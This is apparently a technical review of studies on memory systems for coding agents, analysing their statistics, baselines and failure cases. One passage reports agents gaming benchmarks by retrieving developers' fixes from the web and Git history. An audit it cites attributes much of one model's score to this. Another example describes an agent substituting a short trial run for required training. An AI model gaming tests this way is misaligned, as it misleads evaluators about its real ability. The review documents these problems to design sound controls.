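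These gains are small enough for chance to matter. Each version ran three times, so if 19% of tasks change outcome between identical runs here, as they did for Renor, the standard error of each single-run gain is $\sqrt{0.19/(3 \times 491)} \approx 0.011$, or 1.1 points. None of the three gains reaches two standard errors. Their mean, 1.7 points, is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so insights probably help a little. On SWE-bench Verified alone, insights added about 22 successes in 900 runs across the three models, or 1.7 standard errors.

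### Does abstraction explain the ranking?

The agent solved the most tasks with insights, followed by summaries, workflows and trajectories. Kim and colleagues conclude that more abstract records transfer better and that raw trajectories often cause negative transfer. Compared with no memory, trajectories did lead the agent to solve four fewer tasks on Terminal-Bench 2 and one fewer on MLGym-Bench. But on SWE-bench Verified they added as many tasks as insights did, and on LiveCodeBench they added one more than insights did. Across all runs, the agent succeeded about 645 times with trajectories and 641 times without memory, so trajectories seem to make little difference on average.

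Trajectories also differ from insights in more than format. They are much longer, and the system finds them with a different query. The form of a record matters within a single repository too. In the study by Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, retrieval was most accurate when records were divided into phases of work, and *VibeMemBench* (2026) traces most failures of supplied records to the volume of transcript in them.

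To measure abstraction, Kim and colleagues embedded the records and checked how strongly those from the same benchmark clustered together. One of their two statistics is the Davies–Bouldin index,

$$\text{DB} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_{j \ne i} \frac{s_i + s_j}{d_{ij}}$$

where $K$ is the number of benchmarks, $s_i$ is the spread of benchmark $i$'s records around their centre and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two centres. It is high when the clusters overlap. The other, the local inverse Simpson's index, takes the records nearest to a given record and computes $1/\sum_b p_b^2$, where $p_b$ is the share that come from benchmark $b$. It is 1 if all the neighbours come from one benchmark and 3 if they come equally from three.

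Both statistics rose as the format became more general. This shows that it is harder to tell where an insight came from, but not that the insight is more useful. A platitude such as "think carefully" would also score as highly abstract.

Comparing specific insights with general ones is a better test, because the format stays the same. A model tried to guess the original task from each insight alone, and an insight counted as specific if the guess was close. The agent ran once with only the most specific 30% of the insights and once with only the least specific 30%. Over three runs on three benchmarks, it succeeded about 469 times in 870 with the specific insights and 478 times with the general ones. At Renor's rate of variation, two identical versions would typically differ by about 13 successes. The general insights did better, as the theory predicts, but a gap of nine is weak evidence for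 it.

Kim and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. It splits the embedding of a record into a part $u$ that is common to all domains and a part $v$ specific to its own, and defines abstraction as the common part's share of the squared length:

$$A = \frac{|u|^2}{|u|^2 + |v|^2}$$

For a new task with embedding $x$, the usefulness of the record is then proportional to $x \cdot u - x \cdot v$, so the record is more useful when the task is similar to its general part and less useful when the task is similar to its specific part. They prove that the expected benefit rises with $A$, but this follows almost directly from the minus sign. The model assumes that specific details from another domain can only mislead. But an exact error message from a library that both tasks use could save the agent several steps.

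### What the lessons did

GPT-5 classified how memory had helped on the tasks that the agent solved with insights but not without them. Most of the help was procedural, such as working in small steps, writing a test, following the required output format or coping with a missing package. Advice about algorithms accounted for only 5.5%. This is plausible, since a sorting algorithm from a programming contest is rarely useful for fixing a bug in Django. But all ten categories described a way in which memory had helped, so GPT-5 had to credit memory even if the agent had succeeded by luck and would have solved the task on a rerun without memory.

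One of the paper's examples has this problem. In a Django task about combining two kinds of database calculation, the agent without memory planned an edit to `aggregates.py` and failed. With an insight from LiveCodeBench about writing quick inline tests, it planned an edit to `query.py` and succeeded. The insight may explain why the agent tested its work, but it contains nothing about which file to edit, the visible difference between the two plans.

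Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and found three causes. Sometimes a record that resembled the task only on the surface misled the agent. Sometimes the agent read advice about checking and then trusted its own quick checks too much. It also sometimes applied a good practice where it didn't belong. They don't report how often each cause occurred.

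In one failure, a workflow for writing an R file led the agent to overwrite the files of a C++ exercise without looking at their structure. In another, the agent had to train a program to navigate a maze, and it retrieved an insight about checking that the necessary files exist before running resource-intensive experiments. The agent used this advice to justify a short trial run in place of the full training. The insight was in the most abstract format, so abstraction does not prevent this kind of mistake.

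### Compared with ReasoningBank and Agent KB

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the title, description and content structure that Kim and colleagues use for insights. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes at most three lessons, strategies if it succeeded and warnings if it failed. The store starts empty and fills as the agent works through a benchmark. For each new task, the system embeds the task text, finds the most similar past task and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions.

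The judge's verdicts matched the true outcome only 72.7% of the time on web shopping tasks, but simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% gave similar results. Lessons from one past task helped more than lessons from several. The agent completed 73 of 187 shopping tasks without memory, 93 with lessons from one past task, and 86, 85 and 83 with lessons from two, three and four.

On SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank raised the resolution rate from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shen and colleagues ran their own version of the method with the same two models and gained only 1.5 and 1.6 points. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed ReasoningBank, also tried showing the agent raw trajectories. Compared with no memory, the agent then solved six more tasks with Flash and three fewer with Pro. Kim and colleagues also found that the agent did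 about as well with trajectories as without memory.

Tang and colleagues also put experience from web searches and general reasoning questions into Agent KB, where two helper agents advise the agent before a second attempt. One retrieves plans for the whole task, and the other retrieves advice on the steps that went wrong in the first attempt. With o3-mini, the agent solved 26 more of SWE-bench Lite's 300 tasks with Agent KB than without it when limited to 50 steps, and 13 more when limited to 100.

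But the agent without Agent KB had only one attempt, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempt and the helpers' advice. An experiment on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, gives some idea of how much. GPT-4.1 answered 91 of 165 questions by itself, 95 with Agent KB's retrieval step removed, and 101 with the full system. It answered 96 when the store held raw logs instead of abstracted experience.

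Kim and colleagues ran all three methods with GPT-5-mini on three of their benchmarks, again using Pass@3.

| Method | Records | Source of records | LiveCodeBench (100) | SWE-bench Verified (100) | ReplicationBench (90) | Total (290) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | 91 | 73 | 10 | 174 |
| ReasoningBank | 97 | The same benchmark | 92 | 75 | 12 | 179 |
| Agent KB | 5,899 | General reasoning tasks | 92 | 72 | 18 | 182 |
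| Memory Transfer Learning | 431 | Other coding benchmarks | 93 | 77 | 17 | 187 |

Memory Transfer Learning concludes that memory from other coding domains is more effective than ReasoningBank or Agent KB. The lead is eight tasks over ReasoningBank and five over Agent KB, but two identical versions would typically differ by about seven tasks if outcomes vary as much as Renor's. ReasoningBank also had less than a quarter as many records to choose from, so its lower score can't show that records from the same benchmark are worse.

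*MUSE* (2026), a memory system for scientific coding agents, provides a cleaner comparison because only the source of the records changed. On the same 140 tasks, the agent solved 62 without memory, 87 with records from a different scientific coding benchmark and 93 with records from the benchmark under test. Records from the other benchmark provided most of the benefit, though both benchmarks covered the same field.

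### When is a record irrelevant?

A randomly chosen insight is a poor control for irrelevant memory, because a lesson from an unrelated task, such as "validate before submitting", can still apply to nearly every new task. If the random insight helped as much as the retrieved one, the cause could be its general advice or just the extra text.

Kim and colleagues report neither of the two controls that would separate the explanations. Adding text unrelated to software would measure the effect of a longer prompt, and adding a random record from the store would measure the value of general advice without selection.

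Their other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether selection matters. Performance on three benchmarks rose steadily as the store grew from a quarter of its full size to all of it. They say this is because a larger store is more likely to contain a relevant record. But if the useful lessons are as general as they argue, a quarter of the store should already contain most of them.

Memory Transfer Learning found no benefit from having a language model choose the three most helpful records from the 20 nearest, or from having one rewrite the retrieved records to suit the task. The agent solved 187 of 290 tasks with plain embedding search, 181 with the rewritten records and 178 with the chosen ones, though these differences are small enough to be noise. In SWE-Exp, by contrast, most of the gain depended on a model choosing among ten candidates. Those candidates were past repairs of similar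 errors, so there may have been more to gain from picking the right one.

### Would a fixed prompt do as well?

If most of the benefit is procedural, a developer could put the same advice in the system prompt and skip the memory store. Some of the lessons in GPT-5's categories are about the agent's own setup, such as how to write files safely from the shell and which phrase marks a task as complete. All six benchmarks used the same agent, so this advice applied to all of them, and a better prompt could have supplied it.

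Kim and colleagues did not test a fixed prompt. The difference between retrieved lessons and a good fixed list is probably no larger than the 1.7-point gain over no memory. Detecting a 1.7-point difference 80% of the time on their benchmarks would take about 5,200 runs of each version, or more than ten passes through the 491 tasks.

There is some evidence for fixed advice outside code repair. *Trace2Skill* (2026) merged lessons from many runs into one document that the agent always sees. On the spreadsheet tasks in SpreadsheetBench, this document beat a ReasoningBank-style search built from the same runs. *TellOnce* (2026), which has coding agents learn rules from users' corrections, compared showing every rule with showing only the relevant ones. Task scores differed by at most 0.6 points, but showing only the relevant rules reduced violations of users' preferences by 1 to 5 points.

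Evidence from repository work is less favourable. CTIM-Rover solved 16 tasks with its fixed list of general lessons, compared with 19 without memory. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested style guides and architectural notes that developers had written for agents, and found no measurable gain in correctness on three Python repositories. However, that study could only rule out gains larger than 10 to 15 points, and style guides differ from advice to test one's work.

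The strongest evidence for selecting the advice comes from Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *XRepoSkill*. They compared successful and failed runs on the same SWE-bench Verified issue and turned the differences into rules. Each rule comes with a short program that checks whether a run followed it, for example whether the agent ran the failing test before its first edit. They use the program to compare, on each issue, the success rates of runs that followed the rule and runs that did not. They keep only rules that appear in at least two repositories. For a new issue, a language model picks the rules that seem relevant.

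Guo and colleagues tested the rules on repositories that were not used to learn them. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks, the rules raised the resolution rate by 10.3 points. When the agent received every rule instead of a selection, the rate fell from 58.4% to 48.7%, or from 66 tasks to 55. This loss is about as large as the average gain from having rules. So even general advice that had been validated against real outcomes seems to need selection, at least when the list is long. A fixed list of five rules might not have this problem.

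It can also be hard to tell in advance how general a lesson is. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, refined written instructions for office tasks. Instructions for handling PDF files improved results by 11.7 points when they came from project managers' tasks and were used on other project managers' tasks, and by 6.2 points when both sets of tasks came from data scientists. Swapping the instructions between the two roles lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly wanted summaries for executives and data scientists wanted data they could analyse, so advice on reading PDFs that sounded general was shaped by the purpose of the tasks it came from.

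## VibeMemBench: four memory systems against no memory

*VibeMemBench* (2026) contains only tasks on which some past experience had already raised a model's success in a trial. Neither SWE-ContextBench nor Kim and colleagues checked in advance that a record helped with the task it was meant for. SWE-ContextBench counted a past task as related if developers had linked it to the new one on GitHub, and Kim and colleagues took lessons from other kinds of task. *VibeMemBench* tests whether the experience that helped one model also helps others, and whether four existing memory systems can draw something equally useful from the same history.

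### How a task entered the benchmark

The benchmark has 111 tasks from 90 repositories in nine programming languages, about half of them in Python. Thirty-three tasks are bug fixes, and most of the others add features, change how a program parses data or adjust its behaviour.

For each candidate task, the researchers looked for earlier tasks in the same repository with a similar fix. They gave each earlier task a score

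$$r = 3\,\delta_f + \delta_d + \min(2, n)$$

where $\delta_f$ is 1 if the two fixes edit the same file, $\delta_d$ is 1 if they share only a directory, and $n$ is the number of code identifiers they have in common. At most 24 of the earlier tasks went to a language model, which judged whether the repairs followed the same pattern. This search uses the new task's real fix, which no working agent would have, but the researchers kept that fix out of every later step.

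An agent then attempted the chosen earlier tasks. A language model wrote a short record with four fields for each attempt: the type of bug, its root cause, the pattern of the fix and a reusable lesson. The model could see the new task's issue text while writing, so it could emphasise the lesson relevant to that task. A real memory system can't do this because it writes its records before the new task exists.

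In the last step, a reference model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempted each new task four times without memory and four times with each candidate experience. The researchers kept the task if the model failed at least once without memory and did better with at least one candidate. The best candidate became the task's "frozen verified experience".

On the 111 tasks that survived, the reference model succeeded in 192 of 444 runs without memory and in 349 with the verified experience. Much of that gain comes from the selection. If a model solves a task in half its runs whatever it reads, a useless record will still beat the memory-off baseline 36% of the time when each gets four runs. The best of three useless records will beat it 60% of the time. Some of the verified experiences may therefore do nothing. The researchers acknowledge that chance inflates the gain, and they don't count the gain as a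 result.

The selection suits a test of whether a memory system can help where past experience seems useful. It does not show how often a developer's next task has a useful precedent, and any gain here should be larger than on ordinary tasks.

### The verified experience in other models

Five other models attempted the tasks four times each, with and without the verified experience. Three of them also ran with an irrelevant-memory control, a passage of everyday sentences. The table gives successful runs out of 444.

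| Model | No memory | Verified experience | Change in points (95% interval) | Everyday text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 298 | 298 | 0.0 (−5.6 to +5.9) | 283 |
| GLM-5 | 244 | 255 | +2.5 (−2.3 to +7.2) | 241 |
| GLM-5.2 | 341 | 357 | +3.6 (−0.9 to +8.1) | – |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 310 | 330 | +4.5 (−0.2 to +9.5) | 307 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 351 | 356 | +1.1 (−2.9 to +5.4) | – |

Every interval includes zero. The average gain is 2.3 points, compared with 35 points for the reference model that chose the records. That average would be about two standard errors from zero if the five results were independent, but all five models had the same tasks and the same records, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. A small benefit is still the most likely explanation.

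The benchmark is too small to measure such a benefit precisely. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of variation in coding agents, cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs on each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. That is about 4,500 runs of each version, ten times as many as each model had here.

All five models took fewer steps with the verified experience, by 2.2 to 10.9 steps per run. The everyday text also shortened the runs, so fewer steps are poor evidence that an agent used what it read and so needed less exploration. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 50.3 steps without memory, 47.6 with the verified experience and 47.1 with the everyday text. GLM-5 took 77.1, 66.2 and 69.3. Kimi was the only model that took fewer steps with the verified experience (2.2 fewer) but almost the same number with the everyday text (0.1 fewer).

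The everyday passage has six short sentences, including "There is a cat sleeping on the sofa." The same passage replaced the verified experience in the prompt for every task. Success fell by 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 points, and the intervals for these changes also include zero. The researchers reasonably conclude that added text alone doesn't explain the gains.

However, the control provides little evidence about the effect of misleading experience. An agent can dismiss a sentence about a cat at once, whereas a detailed record of a different bug in the same repository might lead it to the wrong file. The researchers also didn't match the passage's length to that of the verified experience. An equally long record of an unrelated bug, with the same four fields, would have addressed both problems better.

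### How the four systems store experience

The four memory systems are Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-MEM. Their designers built them mainly for conversation and tested all four on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long dialogues.

Mem0 (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) stores facts from conversations. A language model reads each new pair of messages, along with a summary of the conversation and the previous ten messages, and extracts the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar stored facts by embedding. The model then decides whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete an old one that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. In the paper's example, a user mentions being vegetarian and later wants ideas for dinner.

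*SimpleMem* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) also stores facts, but rewrites them so that each makes sense on its own. It cuts the dialogue into overlapping windows and has a model turn each window into short statements, replacing pronouns with names and words like "yesterday" with full dates. Windows of small talk produce no statements. The system merges related statements, so that three remarks about coffee, oat milk and temperature become one preference. It indexes the results by embedding, keyword and details such as dates.

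MemoryOS keeps the dialogue itself. In the design that Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present in *Memory OS of AI Agent*, a "page" holds a user's message, the reply and the time. The seven latest pages stay in a short-term store, and older ones move to a larger store that groups them by topic. Each group has a "heat" score,

$$\text{Heat} = N_{\text{visit}} + L_{\text{pages}} + e^{-\Delta t/\mu}$$

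which adds the number of times the system has retrieved the group, the number of pages in it, and a term that shrinks with the time $\Delta t$ since the last retrieval ($\mu$ is a constant). The system deletes the coldest groups when space runs out. It uses the hottest to update a profile of the user with 90 traits, including personality and interests.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the original text, but has a model add keywords, tags and a description to each item to form a note. The system embeds all of this together and finds the nearest older notes. The model then decides which of them to link to the new note and whether to revise their descriptions.

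None of these designs has a dedicated way to store a repair. A coding trajectory is mostly commands and their output, and the useful part may be one line of reasoning about why a patch worked. Mem0 and SimpleMem have to pick out that line and keep it intact, while MemoryOS and A-MEM keep it along with everything around it.

### Eleven of twelve comparisons

The researchers loaded the repository's earlier trajectories into each system, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for extraction. Before the agent started a new task, they ran one query and inserted the top-ranked record into the prompt. They ran three models with each of the four systems. The counts are again successful runs out of 444.

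| Model | No memory | Mem0 | SimpleMem | MemoryOS | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 298 | 279 | 297 | 287 | 280 |
| GLM-5 | 244 | 220 | 236 | 253 | 233 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 310 | 302 | 309 | 293 | 292 |
| Total (of 1,332) | 852 | 801 | 842 | 833 | 805 |

Eleven of the twelve pairings fell below the baseline, and MemoryOS with GLM-5 beat it by nine runs. Only the interval for Mem0 with GLM-5 excludes zero, running from a loss of 0.5 points to a loss of 10.6. If no system had any effect, at least one of twelve independent intervals would still lie entirely below zero about a quarter of the time.

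The count of eleven also overstates the evidence, because all four systems share one set of no-memory runs per model, as CTIM-Rover's configurations shared one baseline run. Judging by how often a task's four runs disagreed, the no-memory total of 852 would typically vary by about 12 by chance, and two such totals would typically differ by about 17. The losses of Mem0 (51 runs) and A-MEM (47) are much larger than that. Those of SimpleMem (10) and MemoryOS (19) are not, and both are smaller than the loss of 21 runs with the everyday sentences.

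There is fair evidence that Mem0 and A-MEM did some harm in this setup and no evidence that any of the systems helped. Giving the agent more records didn't change this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate ranged from 61.7% to 65.5% with one to five Mem0 records inserted, compared with 67.1% without memory.

A larger test found almost no difference between Mem0 and no memory. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) ran an agent through all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times with each memory system and four times without. Tasks from each repository came in the order they were created, and the Mem0 store started empty and filled as the agent worked. The agent solved 73.0% of tasks without memory and 72.7% and 72.8% with two configurations of Mem0. The intervals exclude a loss of more than 1.6 points. Mem0 added about 38% to the cost.

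That result is compatible with Mem0's loss of 3.8 points in *VibeMemBench* because the setups differ. The larger test used a different model, and Mem0 ignored tool calls and their output there when it extracted memories, which would keep out much of the noise in a trajectory. The larger test is better evidence of what a developer who installs Mem0 should expect, since nobody chose its tasks for their response to memory.

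Xu, Li and Xu also tested MemGovern, whose cards are made from GitHub fixes and, as noted earlier, might overlap with the benchmark. They audited the cards the agent received and found that some did overlap with the benchmark's source discussions and repair details. Even so, MemGovern raised success by only 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +1.5.

VibeMemBench then used a language model to judge what the agent did with each delivered memory. For Mem0, less than 2% of the entries in an average delivery were relevant to the task. Across all the systems, the agent didn't act on, open or mention at least half of the relevant entries. When it acted on an entry, the judge found 421 cases of benefit and 16 of harm. These counts are rough, because the judge could see the correct fix and left almost a third of the cases undecided, but they suggest that inserting a memory usually has no effect.

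### Why the supplied records failed

*VibeMemBench* examines which step of a memory system fails in the 231 cases where DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi succeeded in fewer of its four runs with a system's record than without memory. For each case, a script compared the supplied record with the verified experience and identified the first step that had failed.

| First broken step | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
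| Coverage miss | The useful past task never entered the store | 37 (16.0%) |
| Ranking miss | The store had it, but the supplied record has nothing in common with it | 3 (1.3%) |
| Form degradation | Relevant history arrived, but without the fix or with the fix buried in transcript | 160 (69.3%) |
| Use failure | A good record arrived and the agent still failed | 31 (13.4%) |

If these labels are right, ranking causes almost no failures, so a developer's time is better spent on how the system writes its records than on better search.

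The low figure for ranking depends on a narrow definition of "ranking miss", which excludes any record that shares a file, directory or identifier with the verified experience. Records from the same repository often share a directory. In 143 of the 231 cases, the closest connection was a shared directory or identifier, and only 55 of the supplied records matched text from the same past run. Many people would consider a record of a different task in the same directory the wrong record, however well written.

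The researchers checked the labels by having two other language models relabel all 231 cases without seeing the script's answers. They agreed with the script on 56% and 44% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 and 0.24 between the script and each model, and only 0.35 between the two models. The most common disagreement was over cases that the script called form degradation and a model called a ranking miss. The script and both models each put 62% to 81% of cases in one of these two categories. The labels therefore support the claim that the supplied record was usually worse than the verified one, but not the claim that its form was to blame rather than the search.

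Each system's failures follow from its design. MemoryOS and A-MEM supplied raw transcript, and only their records were cluttered with instructions or shell output from old runs. Mem0 and SimpleMem supplied short facts, and only they turned a specific repair into a general sentence or left the fix out. Their instructions for extracting facts were written for dialogue, where what matters is what somebody said or prefers.

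One task from aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, illustrates the first kind of failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved it in all four runs without memory. The task's verified experience is five lines long and names the file to change, `client_reqrep.py`. A-MEM instead supplied 334 lines about another issue, including its report, reproduction steps and instructions. The agent went to `connector.py`, the file where the old issue had been, and failed all four runs. With a one-line Mem0 record, it solved the task in all four. The fall from four to zero is unlikely to be luck, and the agent's steps match the A-MEM record. But this example was chosen from 1,332 cases, and memory helped in some of the others. With a 23-line A-MEM record, Kimi went from zero successes to four on a task from Hypothesis, a Python testing library.

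To find out why the long records do harm, the researchers edited 62 of the cluttered ones. They deleted the lines that looked like instructions in one version and the same number of other lines, chosen at random, in another. The average number of successes in four runs rose from 1.37 to 1.97 with the instructions removed and to 1.85 with random lines removed. Since random deletion worked almost as well, they conclude that the harm comes from the amount of transcript rather than the instructions.

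A simpler explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being low to rise on a second try. The researchers chose these 62 cases because the agent had done badly with the original record, and they used those bad results for comparison without rerunning them. Suppose again that a model solves a task half the time whatever it reads. In cases where it happens to succeed less often with memory than without, it averages 1.25 successes out of 4 with memory, and a rerun would average 2. That rise of 0.75, with no change to the record, is larger than the rise from either deletion.

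The deletion test therefore can't show that shorter records are better. It lacked a comparison rerun with the untouched record, which would have taken 248 runs. The same problem affects the estimate that swapping in the verified experience would recover 268 successes over the 231 cases, because the researchers picked those cases for their low scores.

The attribution also has no category for chance, so it assigns a cause to every loss. The number of successes fell in 349 of the 1,332 cases and rose in 292. If memory did nothing, about equal numbers would rise and fall, so chance could account for most of the losses. Xu, Li and Xu found the same pattern in individual runs. They looked at 87 runs with memory that failed on tasks the agent had solved four times out of four without it. In 80 of these runs, the agent took no action based on a memory, and the judge found harmful use in only one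 of the 87. Chen, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their study by blaming memory only where it visibly shaped the failing edit.

### The headroom claim

The most practical claim in *VibeMemBench* is about headroom, meaning how far an agent without memory is from solving a task every time. The researchers sorted the 1,332 cases by how many times the agent succeeded without memory.

| Successes without memory (of 4) | Cases that rose with memory | Cases that fell | Cases that stayed the same | All cases |
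|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 0 | 131 | 220 |
| 1 | 49 | 48 | 55 | 152 |
| 2 | 71 | 77 | 36 | 184 |
| 3 | 83 | 74 | 59 | 216 |
| 4 | 0 | 150 | 410 | 560 |

The paper concludes that memory helps on tasks the agent fails and hurts on tasks it already solves, so a system should insert a record only when it expects the agent to have room to improve. Even the verified experience lowered the score on 25.7% of the tasks that a model had solved in all four runs.

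A task solved four times out of four can only get worse, and one solved zero times can only improve. Regression to the mean would produce the same table if memory had no effect. Take a model that solves a task with probability 0.93 on each run. It will often solve all four runs without memory. In four more runs, with a record that does nothing, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.93^4 = 1 - 0.748 = 0.252$$

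So about 25% of such tasks would show a loss, almost exactly the 25.7% reported for the verified experience.

The same effect can explain what happened when DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi received the same record. In 64 cases, one model did better than it had without memory and the other did worse. In 61 of these, the model with the lower starting score improved. The researchers take this as evidence that a record's value depends on which model reads it. But suppose both models solve a task half the time, and by luck one starts with a score of 1 out of 4 and the other with 3. On a rerun, the lower score rising and the higher one falling is 121 times as likely as the reverse.

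The researchers don't correct for any of this in the appendices. They note that cases that start at zero or four can move in only one direction, and they give bootstrap intervals, but they never ran the no-memory agent a second time. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory for answering questions, identifies the same problem in its own data. A memory can do harm only where the model was right without it, so groups of tasks with different starting accuracy aren't comparable.

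Lee and colleagues dealt with this by labelling each task as solved or failed by the majority of three runs without memory, then running the agent without memory three more times. In the second set of runs, the agent failed 9.7% of the time on tasks labelled as solved. With their own system, it failed 4.5% of the time on those tasks, which is less than chance variation alone produced. None of their tasks was code repair, but the method would work for it too.

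The everyday sentences can partly substitute for the missing rerun. They contain nothing that could help with a coding task, so any gain or loss with them is due to chance or to the extra text. The appendices give results for the three models that had both kinds of text. The table shows the change in successful runs compared with no memory.

| Inserted text | Tasks solved 4 of 4 without memory (560 runs) | All other tasks (772 runs) |
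|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | −44 | +23 |
| Verified experience | −51 | +82 |
| Average of the four memory systems | −64 | +33 |

Six sentences about a cat and a library therefore also produce the headroom pattern, with losses on solved tasks and gains on the rest. The results also fit the example above, since the models solved 92% of runs on tasks they had previously solved every time.

On tasks the model already solves, verified experience led to seven fewer successful runs than everyday sentences did, a drop of about one percentage point that is well within chance. On the other tasks it led to 59 more, a gain of 7.6 points and more than three times the typical chance difference. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that past experience can help. It supports half of the headroom claim, that a good record helps where there is something to gain, but there is little sign that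 such a record harms tasks the model already solves.

The four memory systems did worse than the everyday sentences. They lost about 20 more runs (3.6 points) on the solved tasks and won about 10 more (1.2 points) on the others. The loss is probably real, but the gain may be due to chance. A long transcript could plausibly distract a model that was already on the right path.

Headroom depends on the particular model and task, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily gain less from memory. Among the five models, the gain from the verified experience didn't follow the baseline score. GLM-5.2 gained more than the much weaker GLM-5, although Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues report that the strongest models in their tests did worse with memory.

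Inserting records only where the agent has room to improve is sensible advice, but a developer would have to know before the run whether the agent will succeed without them. VibeMemBench's best case is a task with no successes in four runs and a record that shares at least a directory or identifier with the useful one. Memory raised the score in 55% of 58 such cases "with no observed loss", though a score of zero can't fall. A fair test would use one set of no-memory runs to sort the tasks and a second set to measure the change. For the three models, that would take 1,332 more runs, as many as testing another memory system.

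## MemDev-Bench: related and unrelated history in the same repository

VibeMemBench, with its everyday sentences, could not test the more likely hazard of a record about a different bug in the same project. *MemDev-Bench*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, tests this by pairing each new task with earlier tasks from the same repository that engineers have labelled as related or unrelated. The researchers can then deliberately add unrelated history and measure the effect.

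### How engineers labelled the history

The benchmark has 555 new tasks, 344 from SWE-bench Verified and 211 from SWE-bench Pro, and 4,869 earlier tasks, or about nine for each new one. To find the earlier tasks, the researchers took the pull request that fixed each new task and collected earlier pull requests that it referred to, directly or through one intermediate reference, and others that changed some of the same files. A pull request found through shared files had to share at least three with the fix, or all of the fix's files if it changed fewer than three, and the cosine similarity between their embeddings had to be above 0.65.

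Each earlier pull request also had to be merged or closed before the one that fixed the new task was opened. This avoids a problem in SWE-ContextBench, where the "past" task could be the newer of the two. The researchers screened out near-duplicate fixes and backports, which are copies of a fix applied to another version of the software. Reviewers then removed any earlier task that directly revealed the answer.

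A strongly related task helps directly, for example because it has the same root cause or contains code that the agent can reuse. A weakly related one gives useful background but no solution that transfers. An unrelated one doesn't help, even if it touches the same file. A language model proposed the labels, and three senior engineers checked them and kept 87.8%. Three other engineers then labelled 2,270 pairs without seeing the existing labels, and their agreement was 0.88 on Fleiss' kappa. In the SWE-bench Verified part, about 40% of the earlier tasks are related, split almost evenly between strong and weak.

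The unrelated tasks are therefore near misses. Most got into the pool through a reference or several shared files, so they resemble the mistakes of a real search much more than everyday sentences do. The labels are still predictions, because the engineers could see the real fix and judged what should help, but nobody tested whether each related task did help.

### Closing off the web

All the experiments use the 344 Verified tasks, with Claude Code as the agent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. With free access to the web, the agent solved 93.3% of the tasks (about 321) without any memory, but it often found the developers' fixes online. The researchers then told it not to search for solutions and blocked search engines, code-hosting sites and the repository's Git history. They also blocked installed copies of the project, which can be newer than the buggy version. Under these restrictions,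 the agent solved 73.2% of the tasks (about 252).

Some of the 69 lost tasks may have depended on legitimate help, since the rules also block online documentation. But web access left only 23 tasks for memory to improve, too few to show any realistic benefit. The researchers applied the same rules during the earlier tasks, which also kept looked-up fixes out of the memory stores.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found the same problem at Cursor. An automated audit of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 runs on SWE-bench Pro classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. When Cursor restricted web access and removed the Git history, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Runs that retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without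 retrieving the fix. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point. Memory experiments therefore need these controls more when they use newer models.

### Three histories and two groups of tasks

For each new task, the agent attempts the earlier tasks in date order while a memory system builds a store from its runs. The researchers then freeze the store, and the agent attempts the new task three times. They test three kinds of history.

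| History | Contents | Earlier tasks per new task |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Strongly and weakly related tasks | 3–10 |
| Noisy | The same, plus unrelated tasks | 7–21 |
| Repo | All the related tasks, plus recent tasks from elsewhere in the repository | 13–35 |

MemDev-Bench has no fourth history with only unrelated tasks, so its control for irrelevant memory is incomplete. All three histories contain the related tasks, so the experiment can measure the effect of adding unrelated records, but not whether related records help more than unrelated ones would.

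The researchers ran the agent three times on each task without memory to sort the tasks. The 133 tasks that failed at least twice became "Improvement Tasks". From the other 211, they sampled 50 "Preservation Tasks", which test whether memory breaks what already works. They then ran the agent three more times without memory and used only the new runs as the baseline to guard against regression to the mean, a precaution VibeMemBench did not take. The agent solved 35.3% of the Improvement Tasks in the new runs, above the 33.3% maximum possible in the runs used to select them.

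The published counts are hard to reconcile, though. An average of 73.2% over three runs is about 755 successes. The 211 easier tasks can account for at most 633, so at least 122 of the 133 harder tasks must have succeeded exactly once. In the new runs, 68 of those 133 failed every time, far more than expected if they succeed about a third of the time. Perhaps the 73.2% comes from different runs than the ones used to sort the tasks.

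### Rescue and Harm

A change in the resolution rate hides how many tasks memory gained and how many it lost. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore report two figures. Rescue is how often a run with memory succeeds where a run without it fails, and Harm is the reverse. If the agent solves task $i$ in $k_i$ of three runs without memory and in $m_i$ of three runs with it, there are nine ways to pair the runs. Over $N$ tasks,

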